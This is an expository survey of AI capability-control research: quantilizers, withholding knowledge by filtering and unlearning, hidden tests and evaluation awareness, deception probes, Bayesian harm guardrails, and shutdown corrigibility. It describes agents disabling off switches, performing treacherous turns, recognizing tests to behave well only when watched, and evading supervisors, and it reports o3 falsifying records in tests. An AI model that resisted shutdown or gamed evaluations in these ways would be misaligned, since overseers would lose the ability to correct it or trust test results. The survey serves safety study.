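Repetition is the most damaging problem. If a harmful scheme takes three steps, and a person would take each with a probability of 1 in 100, a person would complete it one time in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that chooses each step separately, and ranks the harmful step first each time, completes the scheme with certainty, because the factor of 100 applies at every step. Choosing among complete three-step plans limits the probability to one in ten thousand, but the agent must then decide in advance how to respond to whatever happens. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

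The third step of the proof fails if some actions have hidden benefits. Suppose a person picks equally often between an action with a hidden cost of 100 and one with a hidden benefit of 100. The person's expected cost is 0, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 should have an expected cost of at most twice 0, which is 0. But if it ranks the costly action higher, it always takes that action, and its expected cost is 100.

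A quantilizer's safety guarantee can also fail when the task is ambitious. If people would find a cure for some disease by chance only one time in a billion, *q* has to be about one in a billion before the quantilizer can be expected to find it. With a base risk of one in a million, the upper bound on the probability of disaster is then 1,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The method suits tasks that people can nearly do already, but a superintelligence would be of most interest for tasks they can't.

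The trusted distribution usually has to come from a system trained to imitate people, which may misjudge how likely rare actions are. If it gives a disastrous action a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of the true one in a million, the limit on that action's probability at *q* = 0.01 rises from one in ten thousand to one in ten. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines a related safeguard that penalizes an agent for straying from a learned imitation of a trusted person. In unfamiliar situations, the imitator's predictions are uncertain, so it assigns some probability to actions the person would never take, and a capable agent can take those actions with little penalty. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator that permits only actions permitted by all its plausible models of the person.

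### What it means not to know something

Information theory offers an exact statement of ignorance. Let *X* be a fact the keepers want to withhold and *D* everything they let the system see. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *D*) is the number of bits by which *D* reduces uncertainty about *X*. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no calculation *f* can increase it:

*I*(*X*; *f*(*D*)) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*).

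If *D* carries no information about *X*, the system can only guess *X*, however intelligent it is. This is the only one of the three kinds of stunting that gives an absolute guarantee against a superintelligence, but the condition is very hard to meet. Bostrom's example of an AI that knows only peptide chemistry suggests that the mutual information *I*(*X*; *D*) is rarely zero for facts about the world, because the choice of which facts to give the AI is itself evidence about the world.

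Testing the system cannot show that the condition holds. If a question has four possible answers and the retained documents have no bearing on it, every reader scores 25 percent on average. If the documents rule out two answers, but only through a long chain of inference, a perfect reasoner averages 50 percent, while a model that misses the chain still averages 25. The model's low score reflects its weakness as well as the missing information, and experiments on today's models cannot fully separate the two.

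### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough published test with a fully described filter. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text), after removing documents related to biological weapons from some of the training sets. They were concerned about people misusing openly released models, but keepers could use the same method to withhold knowledge of, say, computer security from a confined AI.

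Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. A small classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8.4 percent of the main training set. The two-stage filter used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense did not decline.

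The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore the knowledge, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. But a filtered model could still use the facts it lacked if it was given them, and it answered well when the researchers showed it a passage containing the answer. A knowledge limit therefore has to cover everything the system reads later, which makes it depend on a box that controls incoming information. None of the defenses the researchers tested, alone or combined, held against the strongest combination of attacks.

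O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This did not clearly help and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. The result might be a warning to anyone considering misleading an AI about its surroundings, although the false documents were probably not consistent enough to be a fair test.

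In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This finer filter preserved more of the models' ability in other subjects. Their largest model had about 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering set it back on medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training computation would have. The effect grew with scale, which is encouraging because larger models might have been expected to infer more of the missing knowledge. However, these models are far smaller than the leading systems, and more training computation might eventually make up for the filtering.

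### Unlearning

Filtering requires training a new model, so many researchers have tried to remove knowledge from finished ones. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Chuan Guo and colleagues, 2020) sets a formal standard for removal by comparing the model after removal with a model trained without the data. Removal is certified to a level ε if the probability of any outcome differs between the two by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, which is a difference of about 10.5 percent when ε = 0.1. The paper achieves this for linear models, which are much simpler than large neural networks. No comparable certificate exists for a leading language model.

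Methods for language models have to rely on tests. Nathaniel Li and colleagues, who created the WMDP questions in 2024, applied a method called RMU to a model with 7 billion parameters. The model's score on the biology questions fell from about 64 to 31 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58 to 57 percent.

Unlearning seems mostly to make knowledge harder to reach, and much of it probably remains in the model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found that further training could recover 88 percent of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a model's processing of a topic, soon wore off when they trained the model further for harmless purposes.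 Unlearning may be enough against a casual user, but a system able to modify itself could undo it.

Even certified removal would apply only to documents, not to the facts in them, because a model trained without a document may still learn its contents from other documents or work them out.

### Can a model work out what it was never told?

Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one experiment, they further trained a language model only on distances between known cities and an unnamed city with a code number. No document identified the city. Afterwards the model could name it as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. They trained other models only on the results of individual coin flips, and these models could report whether the coin was biased.

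This is a small-scale version of what Bostrom feared. A censor who read the distance documents one at a time would find nothing to remove, because the secret can be inferred only from the documents together. However, the researchers found such inference unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. Every document was also a clue to the same fact, which made the inference easier than it would be from filtered web text, where the clues would be scattered among billions of irrelevant sentences.

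Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer when asked who or what B was. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* also appeared to reconstruct little of the missing knowledge, since they scored at chance on the harder questions. But all these models are weak compared with a superintelligence, and larger models did better in *Connecting the Dots*, which gives some support to Bostrom's view.

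Withholding a fact from a system gives more protection for some kinds of fact than for others. A password randomly generated after training, which the system never sees in use, is independent of everything the system knows, so by the data-processing inequality, intelligence does not help the system guess it. The result of a laboratory experiment is partly predictable from general science. A theorem follows entirely from its axioms, so deleting every copy of the proof only delays the system. Knowledge of how people respond to persuasion is probably the hardest to withhold, because almost everything people write contains evidence of it.

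## Can a hidden test catch a system that suspects it is being tested?

A hidden test depends on keeping a system from knowing that it is being tested. Bostrom's tripwires combine such a test with a shutdown mechanism, which is useless unless the test detects the danger first. His "Ethernet port of Eden" is a honeypot, a tempting opportunity to misbehave that the operators create to see whether the system takes it. A honeypot catches a system that misbehaves whenever it can, but may miss one that waits until nobody is watching.

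### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well only while it is weak, is a reason to expect a system to wait before misbehaving. Good behavior by a weak system is poor evidence about its goals, because almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being corrected or switched off.

In *A toy model of the treacherous turn* (2016), Stuart Armstrong tried to describe this scenario without loaded words such as "autonomy" and "intentionality". His agent, L, comes from a Legend of Zelda video game and wants hearts. A shopkeeper, S, wants crystals and has a machine that makes hearts, which he gives L as a reward for delivering crystals. L could get more hearts by operating the machine itself, so S surrounds himself and the machine with ice. He also has a button that kills and resets L, making it lose a lot of hearts. However, L can pick up a bow whose arrows break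 ice and kill shopkeepers. S cannot forbid the bow, because some crystals are behind ice too.

For a turn to occur, L must be able to overpower S, know that it can, and want to. S must be unaware of this, and L must know that S is unaware. Armstrong supposes that S deletes versions of L that look dangerous and copies the productive ones. If some of the traits S dislikes make L more productive, the most successful versions will be those that have these traits without S noticing. A turn could therefore happen even if L starts with no motive to deceive. The argument needs seven assumptions, and the last, that L eventually becomes powerful enough to overcome S, is already much of the conclusion. The model can't be used to calculate how likely a turn is.

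*A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* (Michaël Trazzi, 2018) turns the story into a program. Each episode lasts 200 steps. For the first 100, the agent, Link, has a weak bow that kills the shopkeeper half the time, and then it gets one that never fails. Link gains 1 point for a heart and loses 10 for a failed shot at the shopkeeper, 100 for trying to use the machine while he is alive, and 0.1 for most other actions. It learns by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. After 2,000 episodes, Link delivers crystals for the first 100 steps, then kills the shopkeeper and takes hearts from the machine.

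The rewards explain the change. The weak bow misses once on average before it hits, so killing the shopkeeper with it means losing about 10 points and gaining one heart before the map resets. Delivering a crystal earns the same heart without that risk. The strong bow removes the penalty, so killing him becomes the better way to get hearts.

Trazzi acknowledged that Link does not model the shopkeeper or conceal anything. A commenter added that Link had to attempt the takeover many times in training, which fits a rival prediction by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel better than Bostrom's. In Goertzel's "sordid stumble", an AI reveals its bad values before it can deceive anyone, so ordinary tests would catch it. According to LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, which outcome is more likely depends partly on how common deception is and on whether robust abilities are easier to train than robust alignment.

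The program was also fragile. Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that Link had memorized one sequence of moves and failed badly if it started on a different square. They then trained neural networks on randomized maps where the treacherous turn always earned more reward than honest work. None of the networks learned it, because they stopped exploring once they could collect crystals.

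The researchers did produce the behavior by deliberately training for it. They rewarded one network for crystals in half of its environments and for killing the shopkeeper in the other half, where it had the strong bow. In testing, the network shot at the shopkeeper in all 100 episodes with that bow and in none of the 100 without it. Testers who never supplied the strong bow would have approved this agent. The experiment shows that a network can carry out a treacherous turn, but not that one would arise without such training.

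### How many tests would it take?

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, consider a company that gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned AI would write insecure code at random 1 percent of the time. Such an AI would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99<sup>1,000</sup>) of passing every test, so a perfect record would be very reassuring. But a misaligned AI that recognizes every test and behaves well in all of them would always pass, so a perfect record would leave the odds even.

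Most systems would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a system recognizes a test with probability *r* and then behaves well. When it does not recognize the test, it misbehaves with probability *p*. A single test catches it with probability *p*(1 − *r*), so *n* independent tests catch it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* is 0.5, the results are:

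| Chance of recognizing a test | Chance that 20 tests catch the system | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 64.2% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 9.5% | 598 |
| 0.999 | 1.0% | 5,990 |
| 1 | 0% | No number is enough |

A system that fails to recognize half of the tests is easy to catch. Once it recognizes more than about 90 percent, each tenfold drop in the share it fails to recognize means that catching it takes about ten times as many tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the general rule that if each test triggers the dangerous behavior with probability ε, it takes roughly ln(1/η)/ε tests to reduce the chance of missing that behavior to η.

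Srivastava also proves a lower bound on the error of any estimate of a system's risk based on randomly drawn tests. Suppose a trigger that always causes harm appears in one test in 10,000 but in half of real uses. After 1,000 tests, any estimation method will, in the worst case, be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average. For testers who choose each question based on earlier answers, the proven minimum is only about 0.002 percentage points, so the theorem does not rule out accurate estimates by skilled testers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, some triggers would be impossible to find in any practical amount of time.

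The detection formula assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. But tests by the same team may share a style, so a system that recognizes one will probably recognize the others. In an extreme case, the system is equally likely to recognize all 20 tests or none. It still recognizes half on average, but the chance of catching it falls from 99.7 percent to just under 50 percent. Twenty tests built in different ways are therefore more likely to catch the system than hundreds of variations on one test.

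Independence also fails if the system plans its behavior across all the tests. Suppose the misaligned coding assistant cannot distinguish tests from real work, and the company will reject it if it fails any of 1,000 tests. If it writes insecure code with probability *d* each time, it will deliver an average of 10,000 × *d* × (1 − *d*)<sup>1,000</sup> insecure programs. This average is highest, at about 3.7, when *d* = 1/1,001. If the system could recognize every test, it could deliver 10,000. Unrecognizable tests would prevent nearly all of the damage, partly by catching the system about 63 percent of the time and partly by leading it to write insecure code less often. With ten times as many tests, the average would fall to about 0.4.

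That is the best argument for hidden tests, but the tests have to stay unrecognizable as systems improve. Kovařík and colleagues point to a precedent in computer security, where viruses try to tell honeypots from real targets, so antivirus companies have to keep building more sophisticated honeypots.

### Evaluation awareness in current models

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it by showing 12 language models 413 records of evaluations and 333 records of real use. They asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from a test, and chose the questions that worked best for that model. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen record of real use. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses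 and 1 for a model that separates the two kinds of record perfectly.

The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. These scores are not values of *r*, because a model that labels more records as tests recognizes more real tests but also mistakes more real use for tests. A system that mistook real use for a test would behave well in that use, so this error is less worrying than correctly recognizing a test.

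Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly. The measurements also depend on details unrelated to testing. For example, among records of real use, which model wrote the record accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in scores. The public conversations in the study may also differ from the traffic developers see.

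Researchers can also look for unprompted remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI did this in September 2025 with an experimental training run from the development of OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained the model's abilities and included no alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model was not making the remark everywhere.

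If *r* were really 20.6 percent and *p* were 0.5, 20 independent tests would still catch the system more than 99.99 percent of the time. But the true value of *r* may be higher, because models may recognize tests without saying so. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked how far anyone could trust the other 80 percent of results.

In a test of whether a model will falsify records, o3's rate of misbehavior fell from 95.2 percent at the end of the experimental run to 0.7 percent in the released model, after further training. The share of answers in which the model reasoned about how testers might grade or monitor it also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not determine whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

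Recognizing a test matters only if the system changes its behavior as a result. Hobbhahn described an experiment in which removing remarks about testing from a model's reasoning increased its covert misbehavior, while inserting them decreased it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior. It also cites evidence that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

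The formula can include this difference. Let *a* be the probability that a system behaves well because it has recognized a test, given that it has recognized one. Each test then catches it with probability *p*(1 − *ar*). With *r* at 0.99 and *a* at 0.5, 20 tests still catch it 99.7 percent of the time. The chance falls to 9.5 percent if *a* is 1, meaning that the system always behaves well when it recognizes a test. Today's models seem to act on this recognition inconsistently, so tests of them remain informative. A superintelligence with a long-term plan would have a strong reason to act on it consistently.

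Testers already face this problem. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because its output so often included statements that it was being tested.

### Reading the activations

Keepers could also look inside the system instead of waiting for it to misbehave. One way is to use a linear probe, which takes a neural network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. This is a simple version of Bostrom's idea of monitoring a system's internal processes for an intention to deceive.

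Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested such a probe on a model with 70 billion parameters in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses in their test sets. They still did not think such probes performed well enough to provide a robust defense.

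One reason is that most alarms would be false. Suppose a system gives a million responses a day, ten of them deceptive. A probe with these error rates would catch nine or ten of the deceptive responses but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. A tripwire that shut the system down at every alarm would make the system unusable. Keepers could use the probe to select responses for closer inspection, but people or other programs would still have to tell real deception from false alarms.

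Researchers can also use a probe to look for evaluation awareness. Heidari and colleagues built one for each of six open models from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers averaged the differences in activations within the pairs to get a direction, then measured how far other prompts' activations lay along it. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7, but at several other layers it did worse than chance.

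On one of the tests, at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested. The probe's score on a prompt was also a poor predictor of whether the model would mention testing. This supports the suspicion that a model's not mentioning a test is weak evidence that it doesn't suspect one. However, the test prompts and the ordinary prompts came from different collections, so the probe may partly have detected differences in subject or style.

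Researchers can also use such a direction to change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues in which a specially trained model behaved differently when it recognized a test. Adjusting its activations during the test made it behave as it did with real users. If this worked on a system that had learned to recognize tests on its own, it would reduce *r* without requiring more realistic tests. Reducing *r* from 0.99 to 0.5 would raise the chance that 20 tests catch the system from 9.5 to 99.7 percent.

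Outside evaluators usually cannot use these methods on closed models because they have no access to the activations. Developers can, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model against a probe may only make the problem harder to detect. Probes also need examples for calibration. If a system were much smarter than the people overseeing it, they might not know which of its statements were deceptive, so they would have to assume that a probe calibrated on staged or simpler deceptions still worked.

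### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action just before the agent takes it. A guardrail estimates the probability that the action would cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. Because the guardrail does not infer future behavior from past tests, an agent gains nothing by behaving well only when it recognizes a test.

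The true theory of the world is unknown, so the guardrail uses several theories and updates their probabilities as data arrive. Averaging their predictions could be dangerous if most of the probability is on theories other than the true one. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest estimate of harm from any theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories by probability and count one as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.

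For example, suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and they give an action a 0.1, 5 and 60 percent chance of causing harm, respectively. The probability-weighted average is about 1.7 percent. If α is 0.05, the third theory is excluded because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1, and the guardrail's estimate is 5 percent. If α is 0.01, the third theory is included, and the estimate is 60 percent. A guardrail that rejects anything above 10 percent would therefore allow the action when α is 0.05 but forbid it when α is 0.01.

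The guarantee takes three steps:

1. If the true theory starts with probability *P*, the chance that updating ever pushes it below δ × *P* is at most δ.
2. If α is smaller than δ × *P*, a theory with a probability of at least δ × *P* always counts as plausible, because the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1.
3. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory therefore always remains among the plausible ones, and the highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

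This bound holds at every step, not just in the long run, which is a clear improvement on BoMAI's theorem. It also allows the agent's own actions to influence the data. A simpler version holds only after an unknown number of independent observations from a fixed source, which an acting agent rarely provides.

The main assumption is that the true theory is among the candidates and has a starting probability above zero. If that probability is one in a million and the keepers accept a 5 percent chance of failure, α has to be below one in 20 million. Any theory with at least that much probability can then block an action by predicting harm, even if all the others predict none, so the guardrail may block almost everything useful. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions.

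The guardrail was tested in a simple game with ten options and up to 25 turns. Each option gave a random reward, but a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent had to work out which of 1,024 hidden patterns determined the average rewards. Over 10,000 games, guardrails with a low α rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, they rejected few actions, and the agent often died. At intermediate values, they performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories.

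Even in this game, the guarantee holds only if α is very low. With 1,024 equally likely patterns and δ at 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005. The rejection threshold must also be low because it applies to each action separately. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a true 10 percent risk of causing an explosion, has about a 93 percent chance of causing at least one.

A real guardrail would also need a definition of harm and reliable data about it. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when the records show harm. The two agree as long as the records are accurate. This is the same ambiguity that Cohen and colleagues identified in rewards. A small enough α keeps both theories under consideration. If the theory about real harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper,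 even though the two theories have made the same predictions until then.

No computer could calculate exact probabilities for every theory about the real world, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate them. The proof does not cover that network's errors. An agent that searches for high-reward actions could end up choosing those whose danger the network underestimates. Preventing this is another of their open problems.

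## Would a smarter agent leave its shutdown mechanism working?

A tripwire must detect danger and then switch the system off, and an agent that foresees the shutdown may have a reason to prevent it. This problem has a large mathematical literature, but most of the proposed solutions change the agent's goals. They are therefore a form of motivation selection, although Bostrom listed tripwires under capability control.

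### Why an agent would resist

Suppose an agent earns 1 point a step for 100 steps, and there is a 50 percent chance that its operators will switch it off after step 50. Its expected score is 75 points. If it can disable the switch by giving up 2 points, its expected score rises to 98, so a reward maximizer disables the switch. An agent with no survival instinct would still do this, because it can't do its task while it is off.

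In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues argued that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being off. If the ten rewards are drawn at random from the same distribution, being off is the best state only one time in ten. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument to situations that training did not cover. The proof takes any reward function under which the agent would rather shut down, and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent could keep revisiting. Under the new function, the agent does better by staying on. The more such states there are, the more reward functions favor staying on.

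*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Turner's argument is about shutdown avoidance, not catastrophe, and that feasible technical fixes might remove the threat. It also argues that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has. This last point is fair, because developers do not pick goals at random. But it doesn't apply to the agent in the 100-step example, whose one ordinary task gives it a reason to disable the switch.

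### Making the agent indifferent

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to design a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. They set five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

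The obvious approach is to use the normal utility function if nobody presses the button and give a fixed utility for shutting down if someone does. The difficulty is choosing the fixed amount. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50 percent. By giving up 1 point of normal utility, the agent can lower that chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent. Its expected utilities are:

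| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row, where shutting down is worth as much as working. The two values may not stay equal. If the agent wins a lottery that makes its normal work worth 50, it will have a reason to prevent a press.

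Utility indifference recalculates the amount as circumstances change. The online article *Utility indifference* credits a technical report by Stuart Armstrong with the idea, and calls it the first proposal ever made for solving the shutdown problem. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyzed, an agent that takes action *a* and then observes a press receives its shutdown utility plus a correction:

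*f*(*a*) = E[normal utility | no press, *a*] − E[shutdown utility | press, *a*].

The first term compensates the agent for the work it will miss, and the second cancels whatever it expects to gain from shutting down. Its expected utility is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely. It also shuts down when the button is pressed, because the correction does not depend on what it does afterwards.

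But this agent fails the fourth requirement. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would reduce its normal utility from 100 to 99. Leaving the feature out would lose it 1,000 points of shutdown utility if someone pressed the button. The correction cancels that loss, so the agent compares 100 with 99 and leaves the feature out. Soares and colleagues prove that it will do this however small the gain in normal utility and however large the loss of shutdown utility.

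The agent can also have a reason to press its own button. In their example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10. The correction makes a press worth as much as no press, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

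Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem, but they considered the machinery problem harder. The machinery problem follows from the indifference itself, since an agent that doesn't mind whether anyone presses the button has no reason to keep the button working. This is a serious weakness in a tripwire, because the agent would let the mechanism break to save a trivial amount of effort, even though it wouldn't attack the mechanism out of self-interest.

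Penalties for tampering do not solve the problem either. Soares and colleagues argued that an agent with a motive to deceive its programmers would look for methods the penalty did not cover. They also pointed out that shutdown is hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped at once, but an order to make everything safe first could keep parts of the agent running for days.

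### Learning to ignore interruptions

A temporary interruption raises a different problem, because the agent can learn from it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. If the robot counts these interruptions as part of the task, working outside earns only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors. Another robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

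"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. Pressing the shutdown button makes the agent follow a different policy for a while, as if it had decided to. An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually acts as if it will never be interrupted again. This definition formalizes interruptibility, which means that an agent neither resists nor seeks interruption by its operators.

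Whether an agent has the property depends on how it learns. In another of their examples, each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. An agent can get a reward of 0.9 per step in one room, worth 1.8 in total, or go to a second room and get 1 per step, worth 2. In the second room, its operators may interrupt it by forcing it to take an action that gives no reward. If they do this at least half the time, going there is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account stays in the first room.

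Q-learning, which trained the shopkeeper-killing agent in Trazzi's program, ignores the interruptions. After each step, it updates its estimates using the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even when its operators forced that action, so the agent learns to avoid the second room. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They fixed Sarsa by having it use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

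The conditions limit how far this result applies to a tripwire. The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a permanent shutdown or a button broken beyond repair. The agent also has to explore enough, which means it must sometimes carry on after someone has pressed the button, and the chance that it obeys only approaches 100 percent over time.

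Orseau and Armstrong also made an idealized agent safely interruptible in every computable world without randomness. They avoided AIXI because it may explore too little. Their agent obeys an interruption at step *t* with probability 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1). With natural logarithms, that probability reaches 90 percent after about 22,000 steps but 99 percent only after about 10⁴³. The result refutes the claim that any sufficiently intelligent learner must learn to resist interruption, but an operator could not rely on this agent to obey in an emergency.

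### The test in AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments from Google DeepMind, included one that tested this question. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and a supervisor may stop it on the way unless it first disables its off switch. As the theory predicted, Q-learning left the switch alone and Sarsa disabled it. The paper suggested that the important difference was between off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which can learn about one way of acting while following another, and on-policy methods such as Sarsa, which learn about the way they are acting.

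Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation was wrong. They proved that a "virtual" form of Sarsa, similar to Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version, is on-policy and still ignores interruptions. An agent's response to interruptions depends on whether its learning rule takes account of the changes people make to its actions. They confirmed this by repeating the off-switch test on a smaller grid and adding a fourth method, evolution strategies, which tries variations of a whole policy and favors those that earn the most reward.

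They also built an environment in which an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Both tasks have a flaw that the agent can exploit for an extra point. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks how the agent would behave in the simulation, and aborts the run if it would exploit the flaw there. The agent loses 3 points if the run is aborted.

| Method | Disables the off switch? | Behavior under supervision | Points |
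|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Tries to exploit both tasks, and the supervisor aborts the run | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Same as Q-learning | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | Picks the simulation, where nobody checks, and exploits it | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Behaves well in the simulation and exploits the real task | 3 |

Evolution strategies produced what Langlois and Everitt call a kind of treacherous turn in all 100 training runs. The two researchers prefer the agents that lose 3 points, because those agents show the supervisor that the reward is flawed. Such visible failures are useful for a tripwire, which depends on bad behavior happening where somebody can detect it.

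Ignoring interference has a disadvantage too. In another test, an agent could drink whisky on its way to the goal, after which many of its moves were random. The agents that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and only those that disabled the switch avoided drinking. For an agent to leave the switch alone and also avoid the whisky, its designer must decide in advance which changes to the agent's actions it should learn from.

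Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all learning methods, including those that search directly for a rewarding policy, can be made safely interruptible. Those direct-search methods matter most today because developers commonly use them to train language models. In these experiments, the method that searched most directly for reward was the best at evading supervision.

### The off-switch game

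An agent might also let people switch it off because it thinks they know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that wants whatever is good for a particular person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching the robot off has a value of 0.

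Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the person never makes a mistake, the robot will act only when the action is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

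Suppose the person makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, which is still better than acting. But if the robot learns that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth only 9, so it stops deferring.

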